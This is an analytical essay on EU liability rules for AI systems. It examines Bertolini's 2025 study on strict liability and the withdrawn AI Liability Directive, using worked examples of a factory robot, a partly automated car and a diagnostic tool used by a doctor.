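In 2025 Bertolini kept much of Parliament's draft, including strict liability for high-risk systems and the idea of an operator who controls the system and profits from it. His main change is that only one operator would be liable to the victim. That operator could then spread the cost along the supply chain.

Bertolini also accepted the high-risk category, which he had rejected in 2020. The AI Act makes this easier to defend. A company has to know whether its system is high-risk before selling it, because its duties under the Act depend on the classification, so it can use the same classification to determine in advance whether strict liability applies. But the high-risk category covers products with very different users and makers, so it doesn't help identify a likely defendant the way his old method did with classes such as drones.

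This may explain an awkward passage in his summary. After recommending a single operator, he writes that the law could instead refer to both the provider and the deployer, for consistency with the AI Act. In the Act, the provider is the company that supplies a system under its own name, and the deployer is the one that uses it professionally.

The factory robot's provider is its manufacturer, and its deployer is the factory. If both are liable to the passer-by for the same accident, Bertolini's proposal brings back the multiple defendants he criticised in Parliament's draft. If each is liable only for accidents within its own control, the passer-by must find out what went wrong, which brings back causal uncertainty. His argument holds only if the law specifies in advance which of them is liable for each type of system.

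The AI Act's definitions would settle a case that Bertolini left open in 2020, that of the privately owned driverless car. A private person who drives to work is not a deployer, because the term covers only professional use. If a strict liability rule using these definitions covered such a car, the provider would be the only possible defendant. That would also help with damage to the car itself, which both product liability directives exclude, because an owner gains nothing from a right to compensation if she is the liable party.

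### How far the experts agree

Bertolini cites a broad expert consensus in support of strict liability. He compares six reports that EU institutions commissioned between 2018 and 2024 and writes that five of them call for a separate EU regime based on strict liability. The exception is the consultants' evaluation of the 1985 Directive.

One of the five is his own 2020 study, which opposed a general regime for AI and recommended separate laws for separate technologies. The 2019 experts wanted strict liability only for the more dangerous technologies. According to Bertolini, a 2024 study for Parliament favoured a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. There is agreement that some AI systems call for strict liability, but much less on which ones, and not all the reports favour a single defendant.

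Gerhard Wagner, in *Robot Liability* (2019), instead emphasizes manufacturers' liability, because users lose control as machines become more autonomous. His approach gives a clearer answer than Bertolini's for driverless cars, but it fits drones less well because the operator still decides where and when to fly.

Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, argued in *Strict Liability for AI and Other Emerging Technologies* (2020) that strict liability suits physical dangers better than harms such as discrimination. This is a serious problem for a rule that covers every high-risk system, because these include recruitment software. The harm is plain when a robot breaks someone's leg, but software may reject a job applicant lawfully. Bertolini would compensate only losses that violate a person's rights, so the applicant would still have to show that the rejection was unlawful. She might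 need to examine how the software works to do so, in which case strict liability would save her little effort.

The law and economics scholars Guerra, Parisi and Pi proposed "manufacturer residual liability" in *Liability for Robots II* (2022). Careless operators and victims would bear the losses they cause, and the manufacturer would pay for accidents in which nobody was careless. This keeps users careful, and the evidence from light aircraft suggests that this is worth doing. But a court must decide whether anyone was careless before the victim knows whom to sue. Bertolini's rule could preserve some of this incentive if the manufacturer paid first and then reclaimed the money from a careless operator.

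A no-fault compensation scheme goes further than any of these, because the victim does not need a defendant. New Zealand has compensated accident victims in this way since 1974. Bertolini and Episcopo want the EU to use such funds more widely than the 2019 experts recommended, especially for small claims and for devices such as robotic prostheses, whose users may be too few to support an insurance market. They treat funds as an alternative where insurance fails, not as a general replacement for liability. If compensation is the main purpose, however, there is a strong case for making a fund the first choice. Its weakness is that makers of dangerous and safe systems may pay the same fee, unless there is enough accident data to charge them differently.

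## The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive. It would have kept each country's fault-based rules and made them easier for victims to use, rather than introducing strict liability or a compensation fund. Bertolini thought no directive would be better than this one. The Commission had already decided to withdraw the proposal by the time Parliament published his 2025 study.

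### How the proposal would have worked

Suppose the passer-by hit by the factory's robot sues the factory for carelessness, and the robot counts as a high-risk AI system. Article 3 would have let her ask a court to order the factory or the robot's provider to disclose evidence, such as the robot's logs. She could have done this even before suing, if she had already asked for the evidence and been refused. She would also have needed enough facts to make her claim plausible. If the factory disobeyed the order during the lawsuit, the court would have presumed the breach of duty she was trying to prove. The 2024 Product Liability Directive has similar disclosure rules, but they don't help her against a factory that merely uses the robot.

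Article 4 dealt with causation. The court would have presumed that the factory's fault led to the robot's output, meaning whatever the robot did or failed to do, if:

- the factory breached a duty of care that exists to prevent this kind of damage (she could prove this, or the court could presume it under Article 3);
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the robot's output; and
- she proved that the output caused her injury.

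The robot's case fits one of the Commission's own examples, in which a system causes damage outside the area where it should have operated. If the factory never set the limits of the robot's working area, although the instructions required it to, the court would presume that this failure led the robot to drive into the street. The factory could rebut the presumption by showing that the failure could not have had that effect. A failure to file paperwork would not trigger the presumption, because it does not affect how a robot moves.

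A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system could rely on the presumption only if the provider had breached certain AI Act duties, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. The presumption did not apply against private users who simply switched a system on and used it as intended. For systems that were not high-risk, it applied only if causation would be excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

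### The car and the doctor

Bertolini tests the proposal on the case of a partly automated car that leaves the road on a bend and hits a parked vehicle. A component may have failed, or the driver may have switched off the automated system or ignored the car's warnings to take back control.

The owner of the parked vehicle has to prove that an AI system's output caused the damage, and Bertolini finds two ways to read this requirement. If the "AI system" is the whole car, the proof is easy because the car hit the parked vehicle. He objects that this reading comes close to strict liability for every accident that happens while someone is using the technology, even if the technology did not cause it. If the "AI system" is only the driving software, the owner must first prove that the software, not the driver, took the car off the road. The Commission had itself recognised that this proof could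 be too difficult for a victim.

His objection to the first reading is overstated. The owner would still have to prove a breach of duty that was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output. If the driver had switched the automation off, poor training data could hardly have affected the steering.

The second reading causes more problems, though disclosure would sometimes solve them. A log showing that the software was off would settle the matter. But if the software asked the driver to take over two seconds before the bend, someone must still decide whether a human could have reacted in time, and the directive offered the owner no help with that.

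Bertolini's other example is a doctor in private practice who uses a diagnostic system. Courts normally judge malpractice by what one could expect of that doctor in those circumstances. Under Article 4(3) of the proposal, a deployer could be at fault for not following the system's instructions. Bertolini fears that courts would judge malpractice only by whether the doctor followed them, so that doctors who use AI would face a different test from colleagues who do not. Alternatively, courts might attribute every wrong diagnosis to the doctor, in which case the directive would never apply.

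The text gives little support to the first fear. The European Commission wrote in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that national law would still define fault and that a deployer could also be at fault for breaching other duties of care. A patient who could not show that the doctor ignored the instructions might lose the presumption but would keep her ordinary malpractice claim.

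The second fear is better founded. In Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), Cristina Frattone points to a recital that excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice. Most diagnostic software does only that. Frattone considers the exclusion a serious weakness because people often rely heavily on a machine's recommendation. She thinks courts could have limited the exclusion by treating a decision as the system's own when the system had substantially shaped it, as the Court of Justice did in a case on credit scoring.

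### The charge of circularity

From these examples Bertolini derives three scenarios:

| What happened | Would the presumption help, according to Bertolini? |
|---|---|
| The defendant broke a general rule, such as a traffic rule, while using AI | No |
| The defendant broke a rule specific to AI | Yes, if the other conditions are met |
| The defendant broke no AI rule, and other people or outside events caused the damage | No |

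Bertolini concludes that the proposed AI Liability Directive is circular because a victim must work out whether the AI system caused the damage before she can get help proving causation.

He misreads the proposal in the first scenario. Article 4 covered breaches of any duty of care under EU or national law intended to prevent the damage in question, and the recitals mention traffic rules. His description is right only for claims against providers of high-risk systems. In the third scenario, the defendant did nothing wrong, so a presumption linking fault to the damage cannot help the claimant. That is a good reason to prefer strict liability, but the problem affects all fault-based liability, not just this directive.

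The circularity charge is partly right. A victim has to prove that the defendant's fault caused the system's output and that the output caused the damage, and the proposal helped only with the first. This is the help the passer-by needs, since she can easily show that the robot hit her, but the reason it left the factory is hidden in its software. The owner of the parked vehicle would struggle to show that the software was responsible at all, which the proposal did not address. Bertolini expects accidents of this second kind to become more common as people and machines share more tasks. If he is right, the proposal would have become less useful over time.

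### Four options

The 2025 study compares four things the EU could do with the proposal.

| Option | What it would do | Bertolini's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Withdraw it | Leave AI accidents to the 2024 Directive and national law | Third |
| 2. Adopt it unchanged | Add disclosure and a presumption to national fault-based rules | Last |
| 3. Add a fault-based rule for high-risk systems | Make the responsible company pay unless it proves that it was not at fault | Second |
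| 4. Replace it with strict liability for high-risk systems | Make the responsible company pay regardless of fault | First |

Option 3 is Bertolini's compromise in case strict liability proves politically impossible. He takes its rule from Parliament's 2020 draft, which applied it to non-high-risk systems. The AI Act would define the company's duties, so judges would no longer have to combine an EU presumption with their own country's idea of fault. Article 4 could be removed, and he expects that disclosure orders would rarely be needed.

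He writes that this would achieve "almost comparable results" to strict liability, but that overstates the similarity. If the robot's sensor failed even though the factory had maintained it perfectly, the passer-by would get nothing from the factory under option 3 and full compensation under option 4.

Bertolini would rather see the proposed directive withdrawn than adopted unchanged, for two reasons. First, national fault-based rules would still decide most cases, so the law would be as fragmented as without a directive, and judges would also disagree about how to fit the new presumption into those rules. Second, once the EU had a directive on AI liability, it would be slow to replace it with a better one.

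The first reason is weak because Bertolini also predicts that courts would mostly ignore the directive and use national rules that suit victims better, so the directive would do limited harm. His ranking therefore depends on the second reason.

Bertolini does not discuss the proposal's answer to this point, which was a required review five years after the deadline for member states to apply the directive. The review was to consider strict liability for operators, combined with compulsory insurance. But member states would have had two years to apply the directive, so the review would have come about seven years after adoption, and any new law later still. The EU took 39 years to replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive. Bertolini is probably right that adoption would have delayed a better law, but withdrawal can bring one sooner only if the Commission makes another proposal.

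### How the proposal fell

The proposal never had strong support from governments. *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes a general lack of interest from the start. Parliament suspended its work until the EU had adopted the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission sent Parliament and the Council of the European Union a text revised to match the final Act. The version that the Council circulated to governments replaced "user" with "deployer" and left the basic approach unchanged.

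On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its work programme for the year because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* linked the decision to the technology industry's demands for simpler rules. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Frattone thinks his criticism may have influenced the Commission, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

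Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee asked the Commission to explain the withdrawal at a hearing in April. Cynthia Kroet reported the answers of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, in the Euronews article *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*. Virkkunen argued that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because each member state would have applied it differently, and that she preferred regulations. She also wanted the EU to apply the AI Act fully and simplify its existing digital rules before adding new ones.

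Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through Parliament, replied that "liability rules are needed anyway to create a true digital single market". In 2024 he had worried about overlaps with the new product liability rules, but thought those rules left enough loopholes to justify a second directive. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, supported the withdrawal because she thought existing product liability and national laws gave consumers enough ways to claim. Consumer and civil society groups had written to Virkkunen that week asking for new liability rules.

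In May, Parliament's Internal Market Committee sided with the Commission, calling the directive "premature and unnecessary" and asking the Legal Affairs Committee to propose its rejection. According to the European Parliament's page on the proposal's history, *AI liability directive*, Voss had planned a draft report for June 2025 and a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026.

The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025. Parliament published Bertolini's study eight days later, on 24 July. The withdrawal became official on 6 October, when the EU's Official Journal published the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). The study's Options 3 and 4 were meant to amend a pending text and would now need a new proposal.

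Bertolini agrees with Virkkunen's first argument, because he also prefers regulations to directives. But that argument supports proposing a regulation, and the Commission withdrew the directive without proposing one. He finds the second argument contradictory because the EU said it dropped the liability rules to reduce burdens, but kept the AI Act's detailed duties, which cost companies money before anyone is hurt.

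### Can liability rules be too costly?

Bertolini's main reply to fears of over-regulation is that companies pay only for the harm they cause. This leaves out the cost of running the liability system. Under Article 3, a company that had harmed nobody might still have had to search its records and protect its trade secrets in court, because a claimant needed only to show that the claim was plausible.

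Insurance adds further costs. If a company expects to cause €100,000 of harm a year and pays a premium of €130,000, the extra €30,000 goes to the insurer's expenses and profit rather than compensation. Bertolini reasonably replies that if companies were not liable, people who wanted protection would have to insure themselves, and he expects individual policies to cost more than one policy for a whole business.

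Liability can also make a company do less. Suppose a delivery-robot company earns a profit of €50,000 a year on a route where its robots cause €70,000 of injuries a year. If it has to pay for the injuries, it will close the route. If nobody else benefits from the service, closing it is a good result, because the route does €20,000 more harm than good.

But suppose customers value the deliveries at €40,000 more than they pay for them. The route is then worth €90,000 a year and does €70,000 of harm, so closing it wastes €20,000. The company could keep the route open by charging customers over €20,000 more a year in total, if they stayed. Bertolini accepts that whether a company can pass on costs depends on how its customers react to higher prices. A liability rule can therefore be too costly even if the company pays only for harm it caused.

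His other, stronger reply is that without EU rules, a company selling in several countries must deal with several national liability systems, which is also a burden. But this supports options 3 and 4 much more than the Commission's text. As Frattone points out, the directive left the main liability rules to national law, so companies would still have needed lawyers in each country. She concludes that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

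### A wider law

Frattone makes a better case for the proposal than its critics allow. The 2024 Product Liability Directive covers injuries, damage to private property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, damage to property that a business uses, or violations of personality rights such as privacy. Victims of these excluded harms depend on national law, and the Commission's proposal would have helped them obtain evidence for their claims. A job applicant who suspected that recruitment software had rejected her unlawfully could have asked a court for the relevant records before deciding whether to sue. Bertolini's criticism concentrates on physical accidents with several possible causes, where the proposal was weakest.

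In September 2024 Parliament's research service published an impact assessment by Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, which the Legal Affairs Committee had requested. According to Table.Media's *AI liability* (2024), the assessment found significant shortcomings in the Commission's own assessment. Hacker recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and turning it from a directive into a regulation on software liability. He also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability.

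Hacker and Bertolini both want uniform rules, but they disagree about scope. Bertolini would limit new rules to high-risk AI because he considers "AI" too broad a category, and software is broader still. A law on all software would spare victims from arguing about whether a program counts as AI. If the factory's robot followed fixed instructions written by a programmer, it might fall outside the AI Act's definition, but the passer-by would have the same injury and as little access to the code. This is a good argument for making disclosure available for all software, but a weaker one for strict liability, which would then apply to millions of programs that pose no serious danger.

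### National laws since the withdrawal

Bertolini predicted that without an EU law, member states would write their own rules and then resist giving them up. Italy has begun to write its own. In September 2025, its parliament passed the AI bill that he mentions. The law authorises the government to adopt rules that protect injured people in civil cases, including rules on the burden of proof that take account of the AI Act's risk categories. Italy could therefore introduce on its own something close to what the Commission had proposed for the whole EU.

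This fits his forecast, but it does not show that the withdrawal caused fragmentation. The Italian government submitted the bill in May 2024, when the EU proposal was still pending, and Germany passed its law on automated driving before the proposal existed. The directive would not have prevented such laws, because it expressly allowed member states to keep or adopt rules more favourable to victims. Differences between national courts would be better evidence, but they will be visible only after courts in several countries have decided similar AI cases.

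In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A national rule that defines fault as a breach of those duties, or an EU rule like Bertolini's third option, can help victims only once the duties apply. His strict liability rule could start earlier, because it relies on the Act's list of high-risk systems but does not require a breach of the Act.
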